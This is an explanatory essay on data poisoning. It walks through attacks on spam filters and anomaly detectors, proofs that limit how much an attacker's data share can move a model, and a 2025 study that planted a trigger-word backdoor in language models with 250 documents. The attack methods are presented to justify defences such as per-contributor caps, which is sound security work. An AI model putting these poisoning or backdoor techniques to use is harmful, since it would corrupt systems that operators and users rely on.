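# Why automated learning systems should limit how much data an attacker can feed them

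## How outsiders' data enters a learning system

A machine-learning system is a computer program that takes its behaviour from examples rather than from hand-written rules. To build a spam filter this way, engineers collect messages that people have already sorted into spam and good mail, and a learning algorithm works out from them how to sort new messages. The part that does the sorting is called a model. It becomes less accurate as spammers change their wording and new newsletters start up, so operators retrain it on fresh examples, often every week or every night. In online learning, they retrain it continually or at short intervals while it is in use.

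Learning systems often train on new data from strangers, including spam reports, product ratings, chat messages, web pages and samples of malicious software. Most of these people don't want to mislead anyone, but a few do. They can add or alter training data so that a system learns what they want, which is called poisoning. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that wrote detection signatures for computer worms.

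As one safeguard, a system that learns from strangers should limit how much data it accepts from anyone who might gain by misleading it. Whether this principle holds depends on how strangers' data reaches the model, and a mail filter is a good example of how that happens.

### The route of one report

Suppose a mail provider runs one spam filter for all its users. Users can press one button to mark a message as spam and another to mark it as good. Each press sends a report containing the message, the label, the reporting account and the time. Honest users send 10,000 reports on an ordinary day. Each night the provider trains a new model on all of that day's reports and no other data. The new model sorts all users' mail from the next morning.

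Real filters keep older data and use other signals too, but researchers have attacked a similar set-up. Barreno (2008), in *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, considered an organisation that trains SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter, on all its users' mail and retrains it periodically, for example weekly. His main results come from training sets of 10,000 messages, half of them spam.

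A report begins with a message written by an outsider, such as an advertisement for watches. Someone then presses a button to label the message. That person may be an annoyed reader, or may be the sender, who has opened an account with the provider to mark his own advertisement as good.

Next the provider collects the report and may select what goes into training. Barreno examined the obvious selection policies and found that attack mail gets in under each of them. If the organisation retrains on all mail, that includes the attacker's. If it uses only messages that people have labelled by hand, attack messages still enter, correctly labelled as spam. If it uses only the filter's mistakes, an attacker can write messages that the current filter misclassifies. Barreno called the premise that some attack mail reaches the training set the contamination assumption. He also thought it unrealistic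 to expect users to weed out such mail, since only the most sophisticated could guess that a particular spam message would damage the filter.

The label may come from the same outsider as the message or from someone else. With a report button, whoever presses it supplies the label. *Improving Spam Filtering by Detecting Gray Mail* (Yih, McCann and Kołcz, 2007) describes a different arrangement at Hotmail, where Microsoft asked more than 100,000 volunteers a day to label messages as spam or good. A spammer could still write the messages, but he could label them only if he was one of the volunteers.

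Then comes training. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, write out a common procedure as a search for the model *f* that makes the following total as small as possible:

Σ ℓ(*y*, *f*(*x*)) + λρ(*f*)

Here *x* is a message, *y* is its label, and ℓ is a penalty that grows as the model's answer departs from the label. The last term penalises complicated models, which tend to fit the quirks of the examples and do badly on new mail. The sum runs over every example in the training set, so each report adds one term to it. That term doesn't depend on who sent the report, so a spammer's report counts as much as a careful reader's unless the operator intervenes before training.

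Finally, the provider uses the model to classify incoming mail. An outsider cannot change the model directly, but he can send it mail, and a system that retrains draws its later training data from the mail it receives. Barreno's diagram therefore shows the process as a loop, in which newly classified data joins the training set for the next round.

### Poisoning, evasion, error and disagreement

A spammer who writes "w4tches" to slip past a mail filter is using evasion, which fools a trained model without changing it. Poisoning tampers with the training itself. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned training sets, draws the same distinction and notes that poisoning can affect the model's behaviour for a long time. The spammer's trick gets his own message delivered, while a poisoned filter can keep misjudging everybody's mail until a later training run corrects it. Some attacks need access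 to both training and inputs. To use a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present in the input, the attacker must first plant it in training and then supply the trigger.

An attacker can poison a spam filter with harmless text. In an example from Barreno and colleagues, a spammer plans a campaign around the line "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first sends out harmless messages that read "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The two lines use the same words, so a filter that looks only at which words occur cannot tell them apart. If the filter trains on the harmless version as good mail, the sales pitch is more likely to get through later. The filter has to retrain before the campaign starts, and Barreno and colleagues expect the attack to be harder with words that strongly indicate spam, such as "Viagra".

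Wrong labels also occur without an attacker, as when a user means to click "delete" and clicks "spam" instead. These mistakes are random errors because they fall on all kinds of messages and have no common purpose, whereas an attacker's false labels all push the system in the same direction.

Honest disagreement is harder than random error to tell apart from an attack, because it shifts the training data in a consistent direction. Yih and colleagues studied gray mail, which is mail that a reasonable person could consider either spam or good. They cite an estimate that two-thirds of email users like to receive commercial mail from firms they have dealt with, while the other third call it spam. People also change their minds, and a reader who tires of a newsletter will often report it as spam rather than unsubscribe. The researchers examined 418 messages individually and judged 163 to be gray.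 They selected those messages for a test, so the figure doesn't estimate how common gray mail is, but it does show that gray mail is more than a few odd cases.

The provider can receive identical reports about a newsletter from a tired reader and from the newsletter's competitor. Their motives differ, but the record does not include motives.

Patterns across many reports help somewhat. Yih and colleagues' most reliable method looked for mass mailings with mixed labels, and treated a mailing as gray if between 20 and 80 per cent of its labels were spam. That test is sensible when the labels come from polled volunteers, but an attacker could manufacture the disagreement if they come from an open report button. If 100 readers have marked a newsletter as good, 25 hostile reports would make 25 of its 125 labels spam, which is 20 per cent and enough for the test to treat the newsletter as gray.

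### Letting spam in and keeping good mail out

Some attackers want a filter to let through what it should stop, while others want it to block something legitimate. The second aim can be just as profitable. Barreno and colleagues mention an unscrupulous merchant who would like a security system to block the customers of a rival's web store.

This distinction is one axis of a taxonomy that much later work has used. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, published a first version in 2006, and the 2010 paper sets it out in full. It sorts attacks by their answers to three questions:

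| Question | One answer | The other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the attacker influence training? | Causative: yes | Exploratory: no, he exploits the model as it stands |
| What kind of error does he want? | Integrity: bad items get through | Availability: the system rejects good items |
| How many items does he care about? | Targeted: a particular one | Indiscriminate: a broad class |

Any combination of these answers is possible, which gives eight classes of attack. Poisoning is causative and evasion is exploratory. The watch trick is a causative integrity attack, and it is targeted if the spammer has one particular message in mind.

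For the opposite case, a causative attack on availability, the paper describes an attacker who sends spam padded with words from ordinary correspondence. Users correctly report it as spam, so the filter comes to associate the ordinary words with spam too and starts to block normal messages. The attacker contributes only the text, and honest users supply the labels. Barreno suggests that the attacker might be a contractor who wants to keep competing bids from reaching a client, or a spammer who wants to make the filter so annoying that its users switch it off.

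*Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), which draws on experience of fighting abuse at Google, makes the same distinction in different terms. "Model skewing" means trying to shift the boundary between good and bad in the attacker's favour, as spammers have tried to do with Gmail's filter. "Feedback weaponization" means trying to get legitimate content punished, where feedback is votes, ratings, reports and similar signals from users.

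The academic labels for these attacks have shifted in meaning. NIST mostly uses "availability" for poisoning that degrades a model across the board, and puts targeted poisoning under "integrity". The contractor who blocks one rival's bid therefore commits an availability attack in the Berkeley taxonomy but an integrity attack in NIST's usage. Plain descriptions (letting bad items in, rejecting good ones) avoid this confusion. They also show why a limit on quantity has to cover both of the mail provider's buttons. If it covered only "good" reports, an attacker could still send unlimited "spam" reports against a competitor.

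### What an outsider chooses

Attacker-controllable input calls for caution. It is data whose content, label, timing, quantity or apparent source can be chosen by someone who gains from misleading the system. An outsider can rarely choose all five freely, and the possible attacks depend on which ones they control.

Content is usually the easiest part of the data for an attacker to control. Barreno assumed an attacker who could write any message body but not the headers, the lines that record a message's origin and route. Attackers less often control the labels. NIST gives the example of services that collect suspicious files, where anyone may submit a file but the label comes from antivirus signatures or some other outside process. An attacker who can't set the labels has to use clean-label poisoning, in which he shapes the examples and leaves the labelling to others. *Data Poisoning in Deep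 Learning* (2025), a survey, uses the same distinction to divide the field into attacks that alter labels, attacks that alter content, and attacks that alter both or fabricate examples.

Attackers can exploit the timing of data collection. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) describes an attack on datasets built from Wikipedia. The official snapshot procedure goes through articles in a predictable, documented order, so an attacker can work out when it will reach a page and edit the page just before. The edit only has to last until the snapshot. A filter that retrains every night is similarly vulnerable in the last minutes before training, when staff have little time to notice a burst of reports.

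*Number* is how many inputs the outsider submits. It determines his share, the fraction of the accepted training data that he supplied. If he adds *a* reports to the provider's 10,000 honest ones, his share is *a* / (10,000 + *a*). About 100 reports give him 1 per cent, and 10,000 give him half. *Apparent identity* is who the inputs seem to come from. Creating or buying many accounts to pose as many contributors is called a Sybil attack, and any rule that counts reports per account is only as reliable as the link between accounts and people.

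Under this definition, two identical training sets can have different attacker's shares. Suppose that on Monday a thousand people, each acting alone, report the same message as spam. On Tuesday a script sends a thousand reports of that message through a thousand accounts, with the same label and spread over the same hours. If the same 10,000 other reports also arrive each day, the two training sets are identical, and so are the resulting models, apart from any randomness in training. But the attacker's share is zero on Monday and 1,000 out of 11,000, or about 9 per cent, on Tuesday.

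The definition covers both Monday's thousand real complaints and Tuesday's fraud because it describes the channel the reports came through. One person with a motive could have chosen everything about either batch, and the provider has to decide how to handle the reports before it can learn which kind it has. The two days differ in who chose the number of reports. Nobody chose Monday's total, which came from a thousand people each deciding to send one report. On Tuesday, one person made a single judgement and chose to submit it a thousand times.

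So the number of reports is informative only to the extent that no single person can control it. If the provider could be certain that each account belonged to a different person, and accepted one report from each, Tuesday's script would count as a single report, while Monday's crowd would still count in full. Some cases fall in between, such as when a forum post urges a thousand real people to press the button. Each of them chose to take part, but their judgements are hardly independent, and counting accounts or people won't reveal that.

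### Adding data and changing it

NIST's definition of data poisoning covers both inserting training samples and modifying them, which require different permissions. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, borrow their terms for these permissions from file access. An attacker with "write" permission can alter the stored data, while one with "append" permission can only send new data and hope that it has an effect. Attackers ordinarily have only append permission. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* also observes that an attacker usually cannot access an existing training database but may well be able to contribute to it, for instance through web repositories and honeypots (decoy machines that record attacks), which often collect malicious software for training.

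Formal work on defences often assumes the stronger attacker. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026), for example, considers one who can modify or replace up to *n* samples in a training set. An attacker who replaces 5,000 of the mail provider's 10,000 reports controls half of the data, while one who adds 5,000 controls a third. Replacing reports can also eliminate all the honest ones, which is impossible by only adding reports.

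A provider can use ordinary security to block strangers from writing to the database, since they have no legitimate reason to edit it. It cannot withdraw append permission without giving up the reports, but it can still control how much each person appends.

Two arrangements blur the distinction between adding data and replacing it. The first is a window of fixed size. Suppose the provider trained on the latest 10,000 reports instead of the whole day's. Each new report would then push out an old one, and 5,000 hostile reports late in the evening would remove 5,000 honest ones. Kloft and Laskov analyse learners of this kind, where each new data point replaces an earlier one, so an attacker who can add data can in effect replace it.

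The second arrangement is common in datasets gathered from the web. The maintainers publish a list of addresses, and people training models download the pages later. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* points out that outsiders cannot edit the list but that the pages at those addresses can change. An attacker who buys an expired domain on the list therefore gains control of entries that the maintainers accepted long ago. A limit on new submissions would not stop this attack, because the attacker submits nothing new.

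### The argument for a limit

With these terms in place, the case for limiting quantity comes down to four premises.

1. Outsiders with a motive to mislead the system can write some of the data it learns from.
2. What the system learns moves with the quantity of that data.
3. One more automated input costs the attacker almost nothing.
4. Filtering does not remove all of the hostile data.

The conclusion is that the operator must limit the quantity of data that such an outsider can get into training.

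The argument for a limit requires four factual claims to be true. Outsiders with a motive to attack must be able to add data to the training set, or there would be nobody to limit. The number of hostile reports must affect the resulting model, or a limit would achieve nothing. Each additional input must cost the attacker little once he has set everything up, or his own budget would limit him. Finally, filters must miss some hostile reports, or a limit would be unnecessary.

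A learning system can limit how much data an attacker feeds it and still have a large training set, though the limit alone may not make the system safe. The mail provider can go on taking 10,000 reports a day, or a million, provided that no one person can write a large part of them. It might set a cap, which is a maximum on how much data or influence one contributor or source may have. It might set a rate limit, which is a maximum number of inputs from one source in a given time. Or it might accept every report but give each further one from the same account less weight than the one before.

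## How far a learned result moves as hostile data grows

The argument's second premise is that the more hostile data a system receives, the further its learned result moves. An average, which is about the simplest thing a program can learn, shows how this happens.

Suppose the mail provider wants to spot accounts that send far too much mail, so its software learns how many messages an account normally sends in a day. A thousand honest accounts send an average of 20 each. If the software averages everything it sees, a spammer who wants to raise that figure can open one account, send 100,000 messages from it and lift the average to about 120. A single value can move an average by any amount if there is no limit on its size.

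The provider could ignore any account that sends more than 200 messages a day. The spammer then needs more accounts to raise the average further. If his accounts make up a share *s* of the total and each sends 200 messages a day, the average rises from 20 to 20(1 − *s*) + 200*s*. The average is 38 if he controls a tenth of the accounts, 110 if he controls half, and 182 if he controls nine-tenths.

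The median, the middle value when all the values are sorted, is much harder to move. Suppose the spammer has 999 accounts against the 1,000 honest ones, and the provider has no cut-off. Even if every one of his accounts sends far more mail than any honest account, the median of the 1,999 values is still the busiest honest account's value. With two more accounts, the middle value is one of his, and he can set the median as high as he likes. Statisticians call the share of hostile data at which this happens the breakdown point. It is half for the median and practically zero for an average without a cut-off.

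Hostile accounts can move the median even when they make up less than half of all accounts. If a tenth of accounts are hostile and all of them report high numbers, the median rises from the 50th percentile of the honest accounts' values to about the 56th. If 40 per cent are hostile, it rises to about the 83rd.

No calculation can reliably protect the result once an attacker supplies half the data. A spammer with as many accounts as the honest users could copy their sending habits exactly, but add 1,000 messages to each account's total. The provider would see two groups of equal size and could not tell from the totals alone which was real. A more robust statistic therefore raises the amount of data an attacker needs, but an attacker who can add unlimited data will always reach that amount.

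### A detector that moves with its data

The cut-off of 200 messages helps because the provider has fixed it. Many systems instead check new data against what they have learned so far, so their cut-off moves as they learn. Kloft and Laskov worked out how far an attacker can push one such system, which detects attacks on web servers.

The detector turns each web request into a point, with similar requests close together. Its centre is the average of the points it has learned from. If a new request falls within a fixed radius of the centre, the detector treats it as normal and updates the centre to include it. Otherwise, the detector raises an alarm and learns nothing from the request.

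Suppose an attacker wants to send an exploit, a request that takes advantage of a flaw in the server, but it lies outside the circle. He first sends requests just inside the edge, on the side facing the exploit. The detector accepts each one, and the centre moves slightly towards it. The circle moves with the centre, so his next request can lie slightly further out. He continues until the circle covers the exploit. Kloft and Laskov proved that the edge is the best place for these requests, because the detector would reject anything further out and anything further in would move the centre less. They assume that the attacker always knows where the centre is, which is cautious but reasonable, because someone who can watch the same traffic can calculate roughly the same average.

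The attacker's progress is the displacement *D*, the distance the detector's centre has moved towards the exploit, measured in radii. In the worked examples here, the detector starts with *n* = 1,000 honest points and the attacker wants to move the centre by 3 radii.

Take first a detector that remembers all its data. When the attacker's *k*-th request arrives, the average covers *n* + *k* points. The new point lies one radius ahead of the centre, so it moves the centre by 1/(*n* + *k*) radii. After *i* hostile points the displacement is

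*D* = 1/(*n* + 1) + 1/(*n* + 2) + … + 1/(*n* + *i*) ≤ ln(1 + *i*/*n*)

The inequality holds because each fraction 1/(*n* + *k*) is smaller than the area under the curve 1/*x* between *n* + *k* − 1 and *n* + *k*, and those areas add up to ln(*n* + *i*) − ln(*n*). Rearranged, it shows that the attacker needs at least *n*(exp(*D*) − 1) points to move the centre *D* radii. With *n* = 1,000, moving it 3 radii takes at least 1,000 × (20.086 − 1), or about 19,086 points. Kloft and Laskov credit this result to Nelson and Joseph (2006) and call it surprisingly optimistic, since the attacker's effort grows exponentially with the distance. But a logarithm has no maximum, so enough points can still move the centre any distance.

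With a fixed window of *n* points, the simplest rule is that each new point takes the place of a point lying at the current centre. The average always covers *n* points, so each hostile request moves the centre by 1/*n*, however many came before it:

*D* = *i*/*n*

The attacker now needs only 3,000 points to cover 3 radii. Other rules for choosing which point to drop don't protect the detector. Kloft and Laskov simulated a rule that drops the old point most similar to the new one, so that the window keeps more variety, using 100 points and up to 100 dimensions. The centre still moved in proportion to the number of hostile points, and with many dimensions it moved faster than under the simplest rule.

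In both calculations, the attacker sends every new request. A real server also receives honest ones, so suppose that each new request is hostile with probability *v* and honest otherwise. Honest requests scatter around the original centre. On average, each one therefore pulls the centre back by *D*/*n*, while each hostile one pushes it forward by 1/*n*. The expected change from one new request is

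*v*/*n* − (1 − *v*)*D*/*n*

The hostile data's push stays the same size, but the honest data's pull back grows as the centre moves away. The two balance when the displacement *D* equals *v*/(1 − *v*), where *v* is the attacker's share of the stream. Starting from zero, the expected displacement rises towards that value but never passes it. At a 10 per cent share, the limit is about 0.11 radii, however long the attack lasts. To raise the limit to 3 radii, the attacker needs 75 per cent of the stream, or three hostile requests for every honest one.

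| Displacement wanted (radii) | Hostile points needed, all data remembered | Hostile points needed, window of 1,000 | Share of the stream needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 106 | 100 | 9% |
| 1 | 1,719 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 2 | 6,390 | 2,000 | 67% |
| 3 | 19,086 | 3,000 | 75% |
| 4 | 53,599 | 4,000 | 80% |

If an attacker's share of the data is fixed, the ceiling does not change with the number of hostile points or the size of the window, so he gains almost nothing by sending more data over a longer time. This is the best theoretical support for limiting an attacker's share. It also shows why the limit has to be relative to honest traffic. A maximum of 1,000 requests a day from one attacker is a 10 per cent share at a site with 9,000 honest requests and a 50 per cent share at a site with 1,000. The usual way to limit the share is to cap each contributor's data.

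The ceiling applies to the average displacement, so the centre can move past it in any single run. The variation between runs shrinks as the window grows. Kloft and Laskov ran ten simulations in which the attacker supplied 5 per cent of the data and the window held 100,000 points. The centre stayed close to the predicted curve over 500,000 arrivals in each run.

### Where the ceiling depends on its assumptions

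Kloft and Laskov assume that the detector starts from clean data and that its radius never changes. A fixed radius is realistic because operators usually set it by hand after looking at false alarms. They also assume that honest traffic stays centred on the same point, which is less likely to hold for a website that changes.

Their most doubtful assumption, which they themselves call artificial, is that the detector accepts every honest request, wherever the centre has moved. As the circle moves away from the honest requests, a real detector would start to reject some of them. It would not learn from the rejected requests, so honest data would pull the centre back less strongly.

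All the honest requests lie within one radius of the original centre. Once the centre has moved more than 2 radii, none of them can fall inside the circle, so the detector learns only from the attacker. An attacker who can move the centre 2 radii, which takes at most a two-thirds share of the data, can therefore also move it 3. The figure of 75 per cent overstates the share needed to move it that far if the detector has no other protection.

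Kloft and Laskov's remedy is to watch how many honest requests the detector rejects. If the fraction exceeds a threshold α, the operator restores an earlier centre and stops the learning for a while. With this check, they no longer need the artificial assumption, and the ceiling on the average displacement becomes

(*v* + α(1 − *v*)) / ((1 − *v*)(1 − α))

With α at 0.5 per cent, the value Kloft and Laskov found workable in their tests, an attacker with a 10 per cent share can move the centre by about 0.117 radii instead of 0.111. This limit holds even if the attacker moves it slowly enough never to set off the alarm. But the operator needs a reliable count of false alarms, so Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data back, for example for 24 hours, before the detector learns from it.

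### The test on web traffic

To see what these ceilings mean in practice, Kloft and Laskov recorded 2,950 ordinary requests to a German research institute's web server and generated 69 attacks of 20 kinds with Metasploit, a security testing toolkit. They trained a detector on 1,000 ordinary requests and measured how far outside its circle each kind of attack lay.

The attacks lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii beyond the edge, compared with 3 radii in the worked example. By the formula, an attacker would need to control between 5.5 and 15.2 per cent of the traffic, depending on the attack. Kloft and Laskov summarise this range as 5 to 20 per cent.

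Almost all of these figures are calculated from the theorem. The researchers simulated only one of the attacks with a limited share of the traffic, using an exploit against Microsoft's IIS web server. The formula predicted that the attack would need 15.2 per cent of the traffic. It failed at 14 per cent and succeeded at 16, which agrees well with the prediction, but this is a single case.

Limiting the attacker's share of the data to 10 per cent would have stopped 15 of the 20 kinds of attack, and a limit of 5 per cent would have stopped them all. Whether a displacement of 0.11 radii is small enough depends on how closely the harmful requests resemble the ordinary ones, so an operator can't choose a safe limit without measuring that resemblance.

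The researchers also tried attacks with no limit on the attacker's share of the data, against a detector with a window of 250 points. To get each exploit accepted, the attacker had to replace at most 35 per cent of the points in the window, or fewer than 90 requests. Each request had to be valid and have the right position in the detector's space, which the attacker could achieve by hiding extra text in a part of the request that servers normally ignore. These requests tended to be long, so an alert operator might notice them.

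Kloft and Laskov thought that supplying even 5 per cent of a busy site's traffic could be very hard for an attacker, because the site has so many honest visitors. They didn't think limiting the attacker's share was enough by itself, and recommended combining it with the false-alarm check. Their evidence comes from one institute's traffic and a detector that learns only an average. Larger models can learn separate responses to separate inputs, and some attacks on them need only a fixed number of examples, however much honest data there is.

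### A bound on every learning algorithm

*Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, by Kearns and Li, proves that no algorithm can guarantee an error below *e* once the probability β that a training example is malicious reaches *e*/(1 + *e*). In their model, an attacker chooses the malicious examples freely, with full knowledge of the algorithm and its current state, and the remaining examples are honest. For an error of 5 per cent, the limit on β is 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8 per cent.

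A mail filter can illustrate the proof. Suppose the provider wants to misjudge less than 5 per cent of good mail and less than 5 per cent of spam. Two unusual kinds of message are in circulation, pharmacy newsletters and charity appeals. There are two possibilities:

- Pharmacy newsletters are good and make up 5 per cent of good mail, while charity appeals are spam and make up 5 per cent of spam.
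- The same is true with the two kinds exchanged.

A filter that misjudges either kind misses its target.

Suppose 10,000 training examples are labelled as good. If pharmacy newsletters are the good kind, the attacker supplies 476 charity appeals with the label "good". The other 9,524 examples are honest, and 5 per cent of them, also 476, are pharmacy newsletters, so the algorithm finds 476 of each. If charity appeals are the good kind, the attacker supplies 476 pharmacy newsletters instead, and the counts are the same. He does the same with the examples labelled as spam. The training data then looks the same in both cases, so any algorithm has to guess which kind is good, and the provider has no guarantee that it will guess correctly.

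The attacker succeeds when his false examples are as numerous as the honest ones they imitate, so β = (1 − β)*e*, which gives β = *e*/(1 + *e*). The limit on how far the centre can move comes from the same balance of hostile and honest data, with the displacement *D* in place of the error *e*.

More data doesn't help if the attacker's share stays the same. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, the limit holds for any sample size. A provider that goes from 10,000 examples to 10 million faces the same 4.8 per cent limit.

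Random mistakes do far less damage than deliberate corruption. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that many efficient algorithms can be adapted to learn to any accuracy when labels flip at random, provided that fewer than half of them do. With a malicious attacker, the error essentially cannot be guaranteed to fall below the rate at which he corrupts examples. So a provider can tolerate many accidental spam reports, but the same number of deliberately false ones could prevent it from guaranteeing its target accuracy.

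Kearns and Li's bound describes the worst case rather than a typical attack. The proof depends on two kinds of message that are each just common enough to matter, with nothing else in the data to reveal the correct answer. If a provider has other evidence, such as a few hundred examples that its own staff have labelled, its filter may do much better than the bound suggests.

They also considered an algorithm that chooses from a finite list of possible rules and has enough examples. They proved that if the malicious rate is below a quarter of the error target, any rule that comes close to the fewest disagreements with the training data will very probably meet the target. For an error target of 5 per cent, this means a hostile share below 1.25 per cent. Finding such a rule may take an impractical amount of computing, but keeping the hostile share low enough can in principle protect a system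 against any attack in their model, including ones that nobody has thought of.

### Forgetting old data

A detector that keeps all its data is much harder to move, but people build detectors that discard old data because ordinary behaviour changes. Suppose a detector has a million stored requests and receives 10,000 new ones a day. The site is then redesigned, and honest requests cluster around a slightly different place, still inside the circle. A centre based on all the data takes another million requests, or 100 days, to move halfway there, while one based on a window of 10,000 points takes about 7,000 requests, or less than a day.

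The attacker benefits from the same speed. He needs about 1.7 million hostile points to move the centre by one radius against the detector that remembers everything, and 10,000 against the one with the window, if no honest requests arrive in between. The detector responds to his requests as it does to the redesign, because it receives both only as a run of points in a new place. Kloft and Laskov say that remembering everything defeats the main purpose of online learning, and suggest a large window as a compromise.

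A limit on the attacker's share makes this choice easier because the ceiling *v*/(1 − *v*) doesn't depend on the window. An operator who can enforce the limit can use a short window and adapt quickly, although the attacker will reach the ceiling sooner and the centre will scatter more around it.

How often a system updates can also matter. In *Attacks on Online Learners*, Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023) studied an attacker who alters the labels in a stream of data and incurs a larger penalty for larger alterations. For a simple linear model with the penalty set at 1, they calculated that the model would move 50 per cent of the way from the correct rule to the attacker's with very large batches, 55 per cent with batches of 10 examples, and 75 per cent when it updated after each example. Small batches help this attacker because he has to alter every label in a batch to the same degree,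 and he can suit the alteration better to one example than to many. An attacker who could adjust each label separately would not need small batches.

Their work also shows that a model's answers can change suddenly even when the model itself moves gradually. If the attacker wants every answer reversed, a linear classifier keeps giving correct answers until it passes the halfway point, and then most of them flip. Margiotta and colleagues saw accuracy collapse in the same way in a program that told handwritten 1s from 7s. An operator who checks only accuracy may therefore not notice how far the model has moved.

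*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Hu and Duan, 2026) examines the conflict between adapting and resisting more generally. In continual learning, a model learns from a sequence of data sets, called tasks, usually without going back to earlier ones. The paper studies methods in which each update fits the new task but is penalized for moving away from the previous model. A heavy penalty makes the model stable but slow to adapt. The paper asks whether the model's error would shrink to zero as the number of tasks grew, even if an attacker poisoned some of them.

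Attacks count as frequent here if the number of poisoned tasks grows in proportion to the total. If frequent attacks also push the data in a consistent direction, no choice of penalty can guarantee that the error goes to zero. The proof uses a model that estimates a single number and an attacker who adds the same amount to the data in every task. If the penalty is light enough for the model to correct a bad first guess, the model settles on the attacker's number. If the penalty is heavy enough to prevent that, the model never fully corrects its first guess, even without an attacker. Because this attacker poisons every task, the proof doesn't establish how small a proportion would be enough. But it does show that adjusting the speed of learning can't solve the problem, because a steady hostile push looks the same as a real change.

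Frequent attacks without a consistent direction are easier to withstand because they tend to average out. Hu and Duan found that the model could still converge if the size of the disturbances was bounded, but averaging could not offset disturbances that could grow in proportion to the number of tasks.

Suppose instead that the attacker poisons only a fixed number *K* of tasks as the total *T* grows, but can alter those tasks as much as he likes. Hu and Duan's defence compares each update with the one before and discards both if the comparison scores unusually high. For a linear model and an attacker who alters only labels, they proved that the remaining error is at most proportional to *K*²/*T*. With ten poisoned tasks, increasing the total from 1,000 to 10,000 cuts this bound to a tenth. Doubling the number of poisoned tasks to twenty quadruples it.

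The defence identified every attack in a test on a collection of images divided into 100 tasks, ten of which were chosen at random and poisoned. The model stayed about as accurate as one that nobody had attacked. A method that stores examples from earlier tasks and mixes them into later training did better than a standard penalty method when attacks were rare, because the clean old examples limited how far the model moved. It did considerably worse when attacks were frequent.

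By this definition, an attacker whose share is capped can still be frequent. If he poisons 1 per cent of the tasks for as long as the system runs, his total keeps growing with everyone else's. This agrees with Kloft and Laskov's result, in which an attacker with a 10 per cent share holds the centre about 0.11 radii from its proper place for as long as he continues. The cap keeps the error from growing, but to remove the error the operator has to find the attacker's data and stop learning from it.

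## Whether the share or the number of poisoned examples matters

An attacker who supplies 10 per cent of the data can displace Kloft and Laskov's detector by only about 0.11 radii, however long he keeps sending data. Experiments on large language models, which learn to write by training on enormous collections of text, seem to contradict the idea that the share is what counts. In October 2025, researchers reported that 250 documents could plant a backdoor in a model trained on 260 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Models with much smaller training sets needed about the same number of documents.

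If all poisoning worked like this, limiting volume might be pointless. An operator would have to set a very low percentage limit to keep out 250 documents, and lower it again whenever the training set grew.

### The word-list attack on SpamBayes

Researchers used to state the amount of data an attacker controlled as a percentage. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) showed that an attacker who controlled 1 per cent of the training messages could make SpamBayes useless. The attacker pads spam with ordinary words, and can include a whole dictionary without knowing what mail the victims receive. The lists tested included an English dictionary of 98,568 words and the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups, which included slang and common misspellings.

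SpamBayes gives each word a score from 0 (good) to 1 (spam). If the training set has *N*ₛ spam messages and *N*ₕ good ones, and the word *w* occurs in *N*ₛ(*w*) of the spam and *N*ₕ(*w*) of the good mail, the raw score is

*P*(*w*) = *N*ₕ*N*ₛ(*w*) / (*N*ₕ*N*ₛ(*w*) + *N*ₛ*N*ₕ(*w*))

Suppose the filter has trained on 5,000 good messages and 5,000 spam messages. "Budget" occurs in 50 of the good messages and 5 of the spam, which gives it a score of 0.09. The attacker adds 101 messages that contain the whole word list, and the filter trains on them as spam. "Budget" now occurs in 106 spam messages, and its score rises to 0.68. A much more common word, found in 2,000 good messages and 200 spam, also starts at 0.09 but rises only to 0.13.

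Adding 101 attack messages built from the Usenet list to a training set of 10,000 made SpamBayes misclassify 36 per cent of good mail as spam or "unsure". Nelson and colleagues judged that most users would gain nothing by keeping the filter on.

The figure of 1 per cent understates the size of the attack, because each attack message contained tens of thousands of words. At 204 messages, or 2 per cent of the total, the Usenet attack made up 86 per cent of the tokens, 6.4 times as many as all the original mail together.

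So an operator who limits only the number of messages may be counting the wrong thing. Suppose SpamBayes had refused to learn from more than 1,000 different words in any message. The attacker would have needed 90 messages to include every word on his list once, and about 9,100 to include each word 101 times. Those 9,100 messages would make up nearly half of the enlarged training set, so a limit on messages would easily catch them.

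A limit on length would do less against a narrower attack the same researchers tried. The attacker wants to block one expected message, such as a rival's bid, and includes only words he thinks it will contain. When he guessed half of the words correctly and added 100 messages to a mailbox of 5,000, the filter misclassified the target 32 per cent of the time.

### Training 72 models to find the number

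*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether more clean data protects a language model. The researchers came from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford and ETH Zurich. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the smallest trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion.

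The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets. Each poisoned document had up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents at random through the training data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text. They ran each of the resulting 24 combinations three times with different random seeds, for 72 models in all.

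They measured success by perplexity, which is high when a text's tokens are hard to predict, as they are in gibberish. Each model continued 300 test passages with and without the trigger. A rise in perplexity of more than 50 meant the text had visibly broken down.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, it worked at every model size, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 points by the end of training. In Anthropic's published charts, the final increase with 250 documents is about 240 points for the smallest model and between about 400 and 500 for the larger ones. With 500 documents, the curves for the four model sizes largely overlap.

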